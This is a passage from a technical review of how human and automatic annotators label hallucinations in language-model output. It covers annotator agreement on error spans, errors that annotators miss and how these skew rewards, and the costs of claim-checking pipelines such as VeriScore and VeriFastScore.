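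Annotators may have to interpret even short evidence. The guidelines from Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues include an answer that gives a bank's share price "today, August 08, 2024". The article gives the same price for "today" but is dated August 1, so the correct label is Contradicted. An annotator who overlooks the date would mark the sentence as supported.

A third group of disagreements arises because people set different standards for "unsupported", and these would remain even if everyone read carefully. For example, a summary might add that Paris is in France when the passage only mentions Paris. Bao and colleagues call such additions benign, meaning that the passage doesn't support them but a reader would accept them. They call a span questionable if people could reasonably differ on whether it is a hallucination. Alpha was 0.748 for the clear classes, consistent and unwanted. It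 fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class.

Other projects set rules for what counts as an error. In one example from Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues' guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, based on an article that mentions Docter but not the job. The sentence is labelled Not Mentioned and so counts as unfaithful, although a FaithBench annotator could well call the same addition benign. Wu and colleagues told workers that common sense, such as a bicycle having two wheels, needs no checking, but that knowledge common only in one region does. They admitted that this can be subjective and asked workers to use their best judgement.

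Chang and colleagues handled the problem by separating full errors, where a response adds or drops an entire argument, from ambiguous ones, such as changing "consensus" to "unanimity". The majority vote of five outside annotators matched the researchers' labels in 90% of cases for added arguments and 94% for omitted ones.

When annotators check existing labels, differing standards also explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to each review 50 labelled examples of a model answering from a software tool's output. The reviewers agreed with the labels in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the type of error. Nearly all the mismatches were borderline, and often the reviewer accepted the marked span but would have put it in a different category. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, the kappa between reviewers and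 experts on whether a response contained an error was 0.92. These scores are probably higher than two people working from scratch would achieve, because someone who sees a proposed label may go along with it.

Across the summarization datasets that Huang and Lane combined, the average share of words marked as hallucinated ranges from 3% to 47%. Some of this difference comes from the models that wrote the summaries, since the 47% dataset contains the output of much older systems, but Huang and Lane think annotation guidelines probably contribute too.

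These sources of disagreement need different remedies. Giving annotators the relevant passage helps when the evidence is unclear, and a second reader can catch an error the first one missed. But adding readers doesn't settle a disagreement about what counts as an error, because their votes only show which interpretation is more popular. The people running the project have to decide such cases in the guidelines, and a model trained on the labels will learn those decisions.

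### Adding annotators after a disagreement

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that, after two rounds of training, their 18 annotators were individually right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, the shared label was right 89% of the time.

If two annotators made mistakes independently and had only two labels, both would be right with probability 0.77² = 0.593 and both wrong with probability 0.23² = 0.053. They would agree on 65% of items and be right on 92% of those. The 89% is slightly lower, which suggests some items mislead several people in the same way, and more votes help less with such items.

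For the first third of the data, the researchers added annotators only when they needed them. Two people labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no majority of three out of four, another two did. Under the same assumptions of independence and two labels, 35% of items need a second pair and 35% of those need a third, so the expected number of annotators is

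$$2 + 2(0.354) + 2(0.354)^2 \approx 2.96$$

The label therefore costs about three times as much as a single opinion, but accuracy rises from 77% to about 90% if a coin toss settles the 4% of items still tied at three votes each. Using three annotators on every item would cost the same and give the right label about 87% of the time. Adding annotators only after a disagreement is slightly more accurate in theory because it spends the money on difficult items, but the project has to wait for one round of labels before it can assign the next.

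For the other two thirds, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues switched to three annotators per item. They first removed several weak annotators, whom they identified with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Even so, Fleiss kappa was only 0.46 on cases with three independent votes. The main reason is probably the length of the articles, which ran to as many as 94,000 characters. Rare errors are not the main reason, since about 35% of the responses in the final dataset were unfaithful.

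The rule for adding people costs more for localized feedback than for response-level labels. Take again the ten-sentence response with two false sentences. The two annotators disagree on the overall verdict only 5% of the time, but they disagree on at least one sentence 79% of the time:

$$1 - 0.68^2 \times 0.905^8 \approx 0.79$$

To settle every sentence, a project would need a third person for most responses. That person might judge only the disputed sentences, but would still have to read the evidence. The difference is smaller for a fully true response, at 63% against 48%. A project could limit the cost by leaving disputed sentences unlabelled and training only on the rest, although this removes many of the subtle errors.

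Majority voting can remove a larger share of false alarms than of missed errors. With three annotators who each miss 20% of false sentences and wrongly flag 5% of true ones, the majority misses about 10% and wrongly flags 0.7%. If missed errors matter more, a project could have someone review every mark instead of requiring two votes.

### Preferences that overlook factual errors

Annotators who agree on a preference may both be wrong, if both like a confident response and neither checks it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked for this effect. One group of crowdworkers said whether each of 900 outputs contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

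The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer had by far the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller ones. Some of that difference may come from the error labels themselves. Random mistakes in a label weaken its apparent effect on the rating, and the workers were less consistent about factual errors than about refusals. Agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that penalises rare labels much less than kappa does. (Agreement of 92% with errors in 10% of sentences gives an AC1 of 0.90, compared with a kappa of 0.56.)

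A second experiment tested the effect of tone. The researchers instructed the models, in hidden prompts, to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority, and carefully labelled 300 examples for each kind of error as a standard for comparison. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They found more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

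Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality (0.68). This doesn't show that confidence causes high ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive. Together with the missed errors, though, the correlation makes it plausible that preference training could reward confident mistakes. Annotators saw outputs two at a time but scored each one individually, so the experiment did not test direct choices between responses.

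The workers who missed errors in assertive text had been asked specifically about factual accuracy, so asking about errors directly does not remove the bias. They gave one yes/no answer per response, and Hosking and colleagues did not test whether marking the false passage would have made them check more carefully. A general impression can also affect the answer, since workers reported more factual errors in responses that belonged to a different prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

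The researchers suggest that trained and properly motivated annotators would reduce these problems. The workers who gave preferences for Wu and colleagues had passed a qualification test and could see the relevant passages, so they are probably less swayed by a confident tone than crowdworkers who judge from memory.

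## Agreement on where an error starts and ends

Two annotators who agree that a sentence is false may still mark different words in it. For the false date in the Curie biography, "1913", "in 1913" and the whole sentence are all reasonable marks, but the agreement between them depends heavily on the metric:

| Marks compared | Exact match | Character F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1913" and "in 1913" | 0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
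| "in 1913" and the sentence | 0 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| "1913" and the sentence | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Exact match gives credit only for identical boundaries, so every pair scores 0. Character F1 divides twice the number of shared characters by the combined length of the two marks. For the first pair, that is 2 × 4 / (4 + 7) = 0.73. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is higher than IoU unless the marks are identical or don't overlap.

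### One annotator against the rest

The best data on how people's marks differ come from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of model answers in 14 languages. The organisers of a 2025 competition wrote questions based on Wikipedia pages, selected fluent answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, and had several people mark the errors in each, keeping each person's marks separate. Belikova and Rykov reanalysed the English test set, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, about 11 per answer.

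Each annotator was scored against two references made from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union reference contains those that at least one of them marked.

| Metric | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 |
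| Span Coverage F1 (containment) | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Exact-span F1 falls sharply when the reference is the union of all annotators' marks, because whoever marks the most text sets the boundaries. Suppose six of ten annotators mark "1913", three mark "in 1913" and one marks the whole sentence. The majority reference is then "1913" and the union is the whole sentence. An eleventh annotator who marks "1913" matches the majority reference but scores 0 on exact match and 0.09 on IoU against the union. The union can also merge neighbouring marks into one long span that no annotator drew.

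Annotators' agreement with the majority must have varied widely, with some matching the consensus closely and others hardly at all. If every comparison had the average IoU of 0.56, the average character F1 would be 0.72, but it was 0.65.

Boundary differences account for only part of this disagreement. Belikova and Rykov looked at 6,280 pairs of annotators who had both marked text in an answer, but not the same text. In 22% of these pairs, one person's marks lay inside the other's and both had the same number of separate marks, which suggests that they had found the same errors but marked them more or less tightly. The other 78% include pairs whose marks partly overlapped, covered different text or differed in number. Some of these are boundary differences too, for instance when each person marked one of two errors more tightly, so 22% is probably an underestimate of the share of boundary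 differences.

Belikova and Rykov propose a metric, Span Coverage F1, that doesn't penalise tighter marks. It is the harmonic mean of two shares:

$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{marks lying entirely inside a reference span}}{\text{all marks}}, \qquad R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference spans containing at least one mark}}{\text{all reference spans}}$$

A mark on "1913" scores 1 if the reference is the whole sentence. Swapping the two gives a score of 0, because the mark then extends beyond the reference. This explains why the metric rises from 0.41 to 0.75 when the reference changes from the majority to the union. Since the metric does not penalise marks tighter than the reference, the 0.25 shortfall from a perfect score must come from annotators who marked text that nobody else did, or who left out a passage that somebody else had marked.

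Span Coverage F1 doesn't measure how much of a reference span a mark covers. When Belikova and Rykov kept a single character from each reference span, the score was 1.00, although the marks covered only 3.1% of the reference text and their IoU was 0.03. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a metric that measures overlap.

### Why projects report such different agreement

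Other projects report much higher span agreement than the 0.56 in Mu-SHROOM. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a multilingual dataset in which GPT-4o marked the errors. To check its marks, three people with master's degrees annotated 100 of the English answers. The average IoU over all pairs of annotators was 0.77.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, found agreement at the low end of the range. They marked error spans in the English validation set of Mu-SHROOM themselves and compared them with the organisers' majority labels. The average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.43, and individual annotators ranged from 0.37 to 0.48.

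| Data | What the annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM validation set, Huang and colleagues | A new team marked errors from scratch | IoU 0.43 |
| Mu-SHROOM test set, Belikova and Rykov | Each person marked errors from scratch | IoU 0.56 |
| PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues | Each person marked errors from scratch | IoU 0.77 |
| RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues | Two people marked errors from scratch | 78.8% "consistency rate" |
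| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Reviewers checked an expert's marks | IoU 0.83, character F1 0.88 |

The RAGTruth figure is the hardest to interpret because Niu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated it. The Mu-SHROOM annotators rarely matched exactly, so the RAGTruth figure probably does not require identical boundaries. It could be the share of marks that overlap at all, or the average amount of overlap.

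It also matters how the calculation treats responses without marks. Suppose the 78.8% is an average IoU over all responses, with a score of 1 whenever neither annotator marked anything. In the finished dataset, 43.1% of responses contain a marked error. If each annotator marked that many and the two agreed on 91.8% of responses, both marked something in 39.0% of them and neither did in 52.8%. The average overlap where both marked something would then be

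$$\frac{0.788 - 0.528}{0.390} \approx 0.67$$

The same marks could thus yield either 0.79 or 0.67, depending on a choice that projects seldom report.

No project changed one condition at a time, so the exact shares of the spread due to metric, procedure and answer length are unknown. The metric has a large effect. On the same Mu-SHROOM marks, character F1 is 0.36 higher than exact-span F1, a larger difference than the one between Mu-SHROOM's IoU of 0.56 and *HalluTruthQA-4K*'s 0.83. Switching from the majority to the union changes IoU by 0.10.

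Procedure probably explains much of the remaining difference in agreement. The reviewers for *HalluTruthQA-4K* started from an expert's marks, so their agreement of 0.83 is best read as a measure of how often reviewers accept existing boundaries. Even so, it isn't clearly higher than the 0.77 from PsiloQA, because Rykov and colleagues checked only 100 answers and put their worst-case margin of error at about 9.8%.

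Instructions and evidence affect agreement even when everyone marks errors from scratch. The PsiloQA annotators and GPT-4o were given the same general instructions, which encouraged precise marks on words and discouraged marking a whole answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that their scores were low because they used different guidelines and lacked the organisers' reference texts. They also report that people's spans varied significantly even when they agreed on the underlying facts.

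The effect of answer length on agreement is less certain. A longer answer contains more statements, so annotators have more chances to mark different ones. The incorrect responses in *HalluTruthQA-4K* average 36 words, compared with 131 words for all responses in RAGTruth. But short marks are more sensitive to small differences. Most marks in PsiloQA are under five words, and one extra word can cut the IoU of such a mark considerably, as with "1913" and "in 1913".

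Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, reject IoU as a measure of agreement between annotators, arguing that it ignores all the text they agree is correct and doesn't extend well to more than two people. They instead use raw agreement on all tokens, marked or not, and report 80% for their own data.

That figure cannot be compared with an IoU of 0.77, because it includes characters that both annotators left unmarked. In the 214-character Curie biography, if one annotator marks "1913" and another marks the whole sentence containing it, they agree on 173 characters, or 81%. If the second annotator instead marks the correct date "1891" in another sentence, agreement rises to 96%, even though the two marked no text in common.

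### When a missing mark means nothing

The 2025 highlighting project had the lowest span agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues called agreement on exact spans and the reasons for them "negligible". A low score was likely, partly because the 1,448 highlights were long, with about 115,000 words in total, or roughly 80 each. Two people can easily begin or end such a passage in different places, and exact matching gives them no credit for the overlap. The annotators were also judging what they liked and disliked, which is more subjective than checking facts.

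Nobody had asked the annotators to mark every good or bad passage, so one person might highlight a weak introduction and another a misleading figure, and each might accept the other's mark if asked. The researchers therefore treat the variation as extra information about people's preferences. But unmarked text can't be taken as a judgement, since the annotator may have approved of it, overlooked it or not bothered to mention it.

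Even thorough annotation leaves errors unmarked. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which two people independently re-annotated 408 RAGTruth responses, increasing the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Two members of the RT4CHART team also re-annotated 2,675 responses themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels contained.

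The tenfold increase may exaggerate the number of missed errors, because new annotators can apply a stricter standard or split one long span into several short ones. But the original annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses across the dataset. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that annotators found every error, since two people can miss the same error and agree that the response is fine.

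Missing marks do the most damage when training treats unmarked text as correct. Suppose annotators mark a share $r$ of all false sentences and never mark a true one, and that training gives −1 for each marked sentence and +1 for each unmarked one. The average reward for a false sentence is then

$$-r + (1 - r) = 1 - 2r$$

If annotators find 80% of false sentences, the average reward for a false sentence is −0.6, and training discourages them as intended. At 50%, the average is 0. Below 50%, adding a false sentence to an answer raises the reward on average, although adding a true one would raise it more. If the original annotators had caught only one false sentence in ten, as the 86 and 865 spans would suggest at face value, the average reward for a false sentence would be +0.8.

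A reward model doesn't necessarily correct for errors that annotators miss. If annotators miss errors at random, the model may still learn from the marked examples to treat similar sentences as suspect. But if they consistently overlook one type of error, such as a wrong job title, most examples of that type appear in the training data as correct, and the model learns to score them as correct.

A developer can instead leave unmarked text out of the training data. The remaining text contains only errors, so correct examples have to come from elsewhere, such as sentences an annotator has explicitly confirmed. Wu and colleagues did this to a limited extent by excluding sentences whose facts nobody had checked.

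CH-Wang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by training on pairs of successive revisions, which share most of their unmarked text. But before this preference training, they trained the model to imitate the fully revised answers. Those answers still contained any errors that the annotator hadn't marked and the revisions hadn't happened to fix, so the model learned to reproduce them.

Projects can estimate how many errors their annotators miss by comparing two people's marks, as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from repeated catches. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 errors in a set of responses, and 2 of the errors are the same. The second annotator found 2 of the first's 5 errors, which suggests that each finds about 40% of all errors. The responses would then contain around 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 errors, of which the two annotators together marked 8. The real number is likely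 to be higher, because the calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and people tend to notice the same obvious ones. The method also requires counting two marks as a match when they identify the same error, even if their boundaries differ.

### Making the marks more consistent

The simplest remedy is to convert spans to sentences, as Wu and colleagues did for their factual reward model. A sentence counts as wrong if any part of it is marked, so all three Curie marks give the same label. This is one reason the 92% agreement on sentences in their project can't be compared with span scores.

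Converting marked spans to sentence labels loses detail, since 41 of the 45 characters in the Curie sentence are not part of the false date. It can also create labelling errors. If a mark accidentally runs one character into the next sentence, that sentence counts as wrong too, unless the project requires a minimum overlap.

The lost detail matters for *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a method for finding hallucinated tokens, because one of its two datasets had labels only for sentences. The researchers created token labels by marking every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. Labelling the Curie biography this way would train the detector to treat "She won the Nobel Prize" as just as false as the date.

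Projects can keep span labels by combining the marks of several annotators. Mu-SHROOM provides hard labels, which show what the majority marked, and soft labels, which give the share of annotators who marked each piece of text. With the ten annotators from the earlier example, "1913" has a soft label of 1.0, the preceding "in" 0.4 and the rest of the sentence 0.1. A developer could scale the penalty for each token by its soft label. Training would then concentrate on the date, and nobody would have to decide exactly where the error starts.

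A soft label of 0.4 is ambiguous, however. It can mean that every annotator saw the error but only four in ten included that text in their mark, or that only four in ten noticed the error. Majority voting on each character can also produce marks that nobody made. If three annotators mark "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", "Chemistry in 1913" and "1913", the majority label is two separate fragments, "Chemistry" and "1913". Liu and colleagues found similar problems in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, where one label covers only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer".

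Huang and colleagues compare each prediction with the marks of whichever annotator it matches best, instead of combining all the annotators' marks. A prediction of "in 1913" scores 1 if at least one annotator marked exactly those words. But if one careless annotator marks an entire answer, a prediction that marks the entire answer also scores 1.

Better instructions can prevent some disagreements. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, annotators had to choose spans that were "minimal but complete", meaning long enough to identify the error but without unrelated correct text. One response correctly names the chapter of the Qur'an that has two places for prostration, but gives the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77, so the marked span is just "29". Annotators also had to mark independent errors separately, and to mark the whole response if it was nonsensical or irrelevant.

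A rule like this can't always identify one correct span. Curie won the Physics prize in 1903 and the Chemistry prize in 1911, so changing either the year or the field makes "She won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" true. Marks on "1903" and "Chemistry" are equally short and equally justified, but their IoU is 0. Guidelines can settle such cases only with an arbitrary convention, such as always marking the date.

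Liu and colleagues asked people to rewrite answers instead of highlighting the errors. Forty participants corrected 150 answers from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, four to each answer, and the researchers treated any text a participant deleted as marked. Participants found more hallucinations than the original annotators and agreed with one another more. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting, because participants could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had consulted Wikipedia.

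Participants who rewrite an answer also implicitly approve everything they leave unchanged, because they have to hand in a correct answer, whereas someone who highlights only a few passages doesn't implicitly approve the rest. Rewriting took participants about four minutes per answer, including the time to look up facts.

Deleted text isn't always false, though. One answer said that David Sandberg's first film was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added that it won the Palme d'Or. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the award. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so a developer who labelled every deletion as an error would penalise a correct statement.

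## What automatic claim checking costs

Developers who train a model on its own answers usually need more labels than people can supply, so they use an automatic verifier, which replaces an annotator's reading and searching with calls to language models and search engines. In the most common design, the number of calls grows with the number of claims, which makes labelling each claim look far more expensive than labelling the whole response. Developers can avoid much of that difference by changing how the verifier works, while still labelling each claim.

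### From one response to sixty calls

Most automatic checkers follow the procedure that Min and colleagues introduced with FActScore: extract the claims, find evidence for each one, and compare the two. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, adapted it to general questions by skipping statements that nobody can check, such as opinions and advice. Researchers still use VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5. For the false sentence in the Curie biography, it would work like this:

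1. A model receives the sentence, with the whole response as context, and rewrites it as a claim that makes sense on its own: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913".
2. The program sends the claim to Google as a search query.
3. A second model reads the claim and the search results, and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

Extraction happens once per sentence, and search and verification happen once per claim, so a response with $s$ sentences and $n$ claims needs $s + 2n$ calls. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 23 claims in a response of 14 sentences. That makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls, or 60 in all. The calls took about 104 seconds per response, 83 for the models and 21 for the searches.

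*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) points out that every extra claim needs its own search and verification. The definition of a claim therefore affects the cost. FActScore is meant to check everything and splits sentences into smaller pieces than VeriScore does. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 52 searches per response for FActScore and 33 for VeriScore on the same 50 responses.

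Merging claims before checking them doesn't necessarily save money. *MedSNIP* (2026) tests a method that groups related medical claims into snippets and checks each snippet once. Grouping takes an extra model call per answer, and when GPT-5.4 did it, the whole process cost 19.1% more than checking the claims one by one. The choice of model affected the cost far more. Two of the models tested for grouping cost $0.29 and $23.63 for the same 276 entries.

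Some claims also need more than one search. The verifier in *DeepFact* (2026), which checks the output of research agents, can send five queries for each claim in each of two rounds, so checking 23 claims could take 230 searches.

### Tokens and seconds

Calls differ in size, so tokens and seconds measure compute better than the number of calls does. Li, Wang and colleagues ran FActScore, VeriScore and their own search-free reward on the same 50 responses, using 14-billion-parameter models on two H100 GPUs for all three.

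| Average per response | FActScore | VeriScore | Search-free reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 52 | 33 | 0 |
| Input tokens | 56,000 | 336,000 | 1,500 |
| Output tokens | 5,700 | 3,400 | 860 |
| Time, one call after another | 198 s | 235 s | 57 s |
| Time, up to 100 calls at once | 10.6 s | 10.9 s | 2.0 s |

VeriScore's models process six times as much input text as FActScore's, but VeriScore takes only 18% longer when calls run one after another. Generating output tends to take up most of the time, because a model processes its input in parallel but generates output one token at a time, and FActScore's models generate more. Most of the 336,000 tokens are presumably instructions, examples and search results, since the responses are short. A developer charged by the token pays for all of them.

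Running calls in parallel cuts VeriScore's time from 235 seconds to 11 without removing any of the work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this for their training runs. They sent all the sentences to the extraction model in one batch and all the claims to the verifier in another, and started new searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish. The time per response fell from two minutes to under five seconds, and the checker still labelled every claim. But their setup needed eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 H100 GPUs, in addition to the 40 GPUs that trained the model and generated its responses.

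Another option is to keep the separate checks but give them to a much smaller model. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a checker for responses based on a supplied document. A large model extracts the claims in one pass over the response, and a classifier with 435 million parameters then compares each claim with up to 31 chunks of the document. A response with 23 claims could require 713 comparisons, but the classifier generates no text and fits in less than 1 GB of GPU memory, so the number of calls can be a misleading measure of the compute needed.

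### Checking a response in one model call

VeriFastScore, built by Rajendhran and colleagues, reverses the first two steps. It searches for each sentence as written, before extracting any claims, and combines the results into about 4,000 tokens of evidence. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B then takes the response and the evidence together and outputs a list of labelled claims. This replaces the 60 calls with 14 searches and one model call.

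The average time falls from 104 seconds to 23, which is 4.5 times faster. The researchers report a speedup of 6.6 times, perhaps because they averaged the speedups for each response. Search fees drop by 39%, from 1.7 cents to 1.05 cents per response.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on the output of the slower VeriScore. They ran VeriScore on about 9,000 new responses to produce training and test data, which would take around 260 hours at 104 seconds each. VeriFastScore saves 81 seconds per response, so it recovers that time after about 11,500 responses, not counting one to two days of fine-tuning on four GPUs. Instructions alone did not produce the same result with GPT-4o, which extracted no claims from about 29% of the responses, though they may well be enough for newer models.

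The researchers also trained a version that gives only a score for the whole response, to save the time spent writing the list of claims. It did so badly on new responses that they abandoned it. They consider even VeriFastScore too slow for training that needs immediate feedback, because it has to write out every claim.

Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), a method from Chen, Asai and colleagues, checks a whole response without listing its claims. A model receives the response and eight 512-token passages, about 4,100 tokens of evidence, and judges whether anything in the response contradicts them. The VeriScore reward they used for comparison supplies four 256-token passages for each claim, or about 23,600 tokens for 23 claims. Binary RAR processed two to four times as many responses in the same time, depending on response length. It returns only a yes or no, so a developer who wants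 to know which claim is false has to run another check.

Binary RAR also avoids web searches during training by using pages stored in advance. Collecting them takes one Google search per prompt, with a reference answer as the query, so the number of searches doesn't depend on how many responses the model writes. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than three usable pages. Stored pages work equally well with claim-by-claim checking, and the researchers also used them for their VeriScore reward.

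A verifier that only has to label the whole response could stop at the first unsupported claim, as a human annotator could. But it would then have to check the claims one after another, and checking them all at once saves much more time.

### A reward that never searches

For the search-free reward in their comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues checked claims before training. They had the base model (the model before this training) write eight answers to each prompt, extracted the claims and checked them against a local copy of Wikipedia. This came to about 693,000 claims for the 14-billion-parameter model. They filtered the supported claims into a checklist of about 11 facts per prompt. They also used supported and refuted claims to train a scorer that estimates, without looking anything up, how likely a claim is to be true.

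During training, one model extracts the claims from each new response, another compares the response with the checklist, and the scorer rates every claim. For a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, this took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The preparation took about 20 hours on four GPUs, so the total elapsed time is lower than with FActScore after 78 batches.

The reward uses no fresh evidence, so it depends on a scorer that starts from the base model's knowledge for any claim outside the checklist. If the base model has wrongly learned that Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1913, and the checklist lacks the right date, the scorer may approve the error and training may reinforce it. Training the scorer on labels from Wikipedia reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The reward also discourages the model from stating facts the base model didn't know, as Li,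 Wang and colleagues intended.

The method averages its claim scores and combines them with the checklist results into one reward for the response, so it doesn't use the scores as localized feedback either. The researchers leave rewards for individual sentences to future work.

### A training run with 80,000 responses

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 prompts and the model writes eight responses to each. If the 80,000 responses have an average of 14 sentences and 23 claims each, the full VeriScore pipeline makes 4.8 million calls. A checker that needs one model call per response makes 80,000 model calls, plus any searches.

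| Checker | Model calls | Web searches | What it labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2.96 million | 1.84 million | Each claim |
| VeriScore with stored pages | 2.96 million | 10,000 | Each claim |
| VeriFastScore | 80,000 | 1.12 million | Each claim |
| Binary RAR with stored pages | 80,000 | 10,000 | Whole response |

Checking all 80,000 responses one at a time would take 93 days with VeriScore, at 100 seconds per response, and 21 days with VeriFastScore, at 23 seconds. Neither is practical without parallel processing, because the model can't be updated until its rewards are computed. At the speed of Li, Wang and colleagues' batches, checking the responses would take 46 hours with FActScore and 5.5 hours with their own reward, or 25.5 hours including the preparation.

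A developer could also combine VeriFastScore's single call with stored pages. That would need no more calls or searches than Binary RAR and would still label each claim. The extra output would be the list of claims, which averaged about 300 tokens per response in Rajendhran and colleagues' data. The labels might not be as accurate with stored pages.

### What models and searches cost in 2026

The price of a call depends heavily on the model. *FineVerify* (2026) lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, while *PremiseCheck* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. Search prices vary even more. Rajendhran and colleagues assumed $0.75 per 1,000 queries in 2025, *FineVerify* uses $10, and *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of machine-written misinformation, uses $25. These prices are for different services, so they don't show a trend.

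The table applies these prices to the tokens and searches that Li, Wang and colleagues measured for VeriScore. The responses they measured had more claims than the 23 in the training example.

| Price of 1,000 searches | Cost per response, GPT-5 mini | Cost per response, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.75 | $0.12 | $1.81 |
| $10 | $0.42 | $2.11 |
| $25 | $0.91 | $2.60 |

Checking 80,000 responses would cost from about $9,200 to $208,000. It could cost more if the model reasons before it answers, because companies charge for reasoning as output. It could cost less because cached input is a tenth of the normal price with GPT-5.5, and much of VeriScore's input is probably repeated.

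Checking each response with one model call costs many times less than running the full pipeline. If each call reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500, checking all 80,000 responses costs $180 with GPT-5 mini or $3,200 with GPT-5.5. Searching once per prompt adds between $7.50 and $250. Adding a list of labelled claims, at 300 more output tokens per response, would cost another $48 with GPT-5 mini or $720 with GPT-5.5, which is about a quarter of the price of the original model calls.

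When a cheap model does the checking, searches can easily be the largest expense. At $10 per 1,000, they make up 78% of the cost of a VeriScore check with GPT-5 mini. In *VEX-Bench*, searches accounted for about two thirds of the cost of fact-checking. In *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which checks the results of searches for people, the searches used for checking accounted for $0.75 of the $0.86 spent on each query. Checking an article can also cost much more than writing it. Two cheap models in *VEX-Bench* wrote articles for about 0.1 cents each, and checking each article cost over 20 cents.

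Model prices may fall without search prices falling too. If a model as good as GPT-5.5 cost a tenth as much while searches stayed at $10 per 1,000, the $2.11 check would cost $0.50, and searches would make up about two thirds of that. Storing pages in advance would then save more than switching to an even cheaper model.

A developer who always uses a leading model may not see prices fall. GPT-5.5 costs more per token than the rates Rykov and colleagues used to calculate their GPT-4o bill in 2025, which were $4 for input and $16 for output.

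### The same work done by people

Automatic checking saves the most over human labelling when the evidence is already available. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers and models mark errors in texts of about 118 words on weather, phones and football matches. The annotators could compare each text with the data it described.

| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 outputs | Time per output |
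|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $500 | 129 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $10.50 | 9 s |
| o3-mini | $3.60 | 22 s |

The crowdworkers cost about 139 times as much as o3-mini, even though the models also had to give a reason for each mark. These rates don't include the cost of refining the guidelines or selecting annotators with a qualification test.

Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for PsiloQA cost $535. The finished dataset has about 70,000 answers, so labelling each one cost less than a cent. They estimate that human span labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost roughly $3,000, or about $0.51 for each of the 5,934 responses, which is almost exactly what Kasner and colleagues paid. GPT-4o had an easy version of the task, because it received both the relevant passage and a correct answer.

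Automatic checking saves less when the checker has to search. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFE, a checker that uses a language model to write Google queries for each claim. SAFE cost about $0.19 per response with GPT-3.5, roughly a twentieth of the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues had paid human checkers. Min and colleagues used their own automatic version of FActScore to score 6,500 responses, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

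That twentyfold advantage doesn't hold for every current model. A VeriScore check with GPT-5.5 costs $1.81 to $2.60 at the prices above, around half of the $4 for human checking. With GPT-5 mini, the check costs 3% to 23% of that amount. Hundredfold savings therefore depend on supplying the evidence in advance, using a cheap model, or both.

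## How closely automatic checkers agree with people and with each other

Automatic labels cost far less than human labels, but they help training only if they are about as accurate. Researchers usually test their accuracy by comparing a model's labels with people's. The results are hard to interpret when people's labels are often wrong too.

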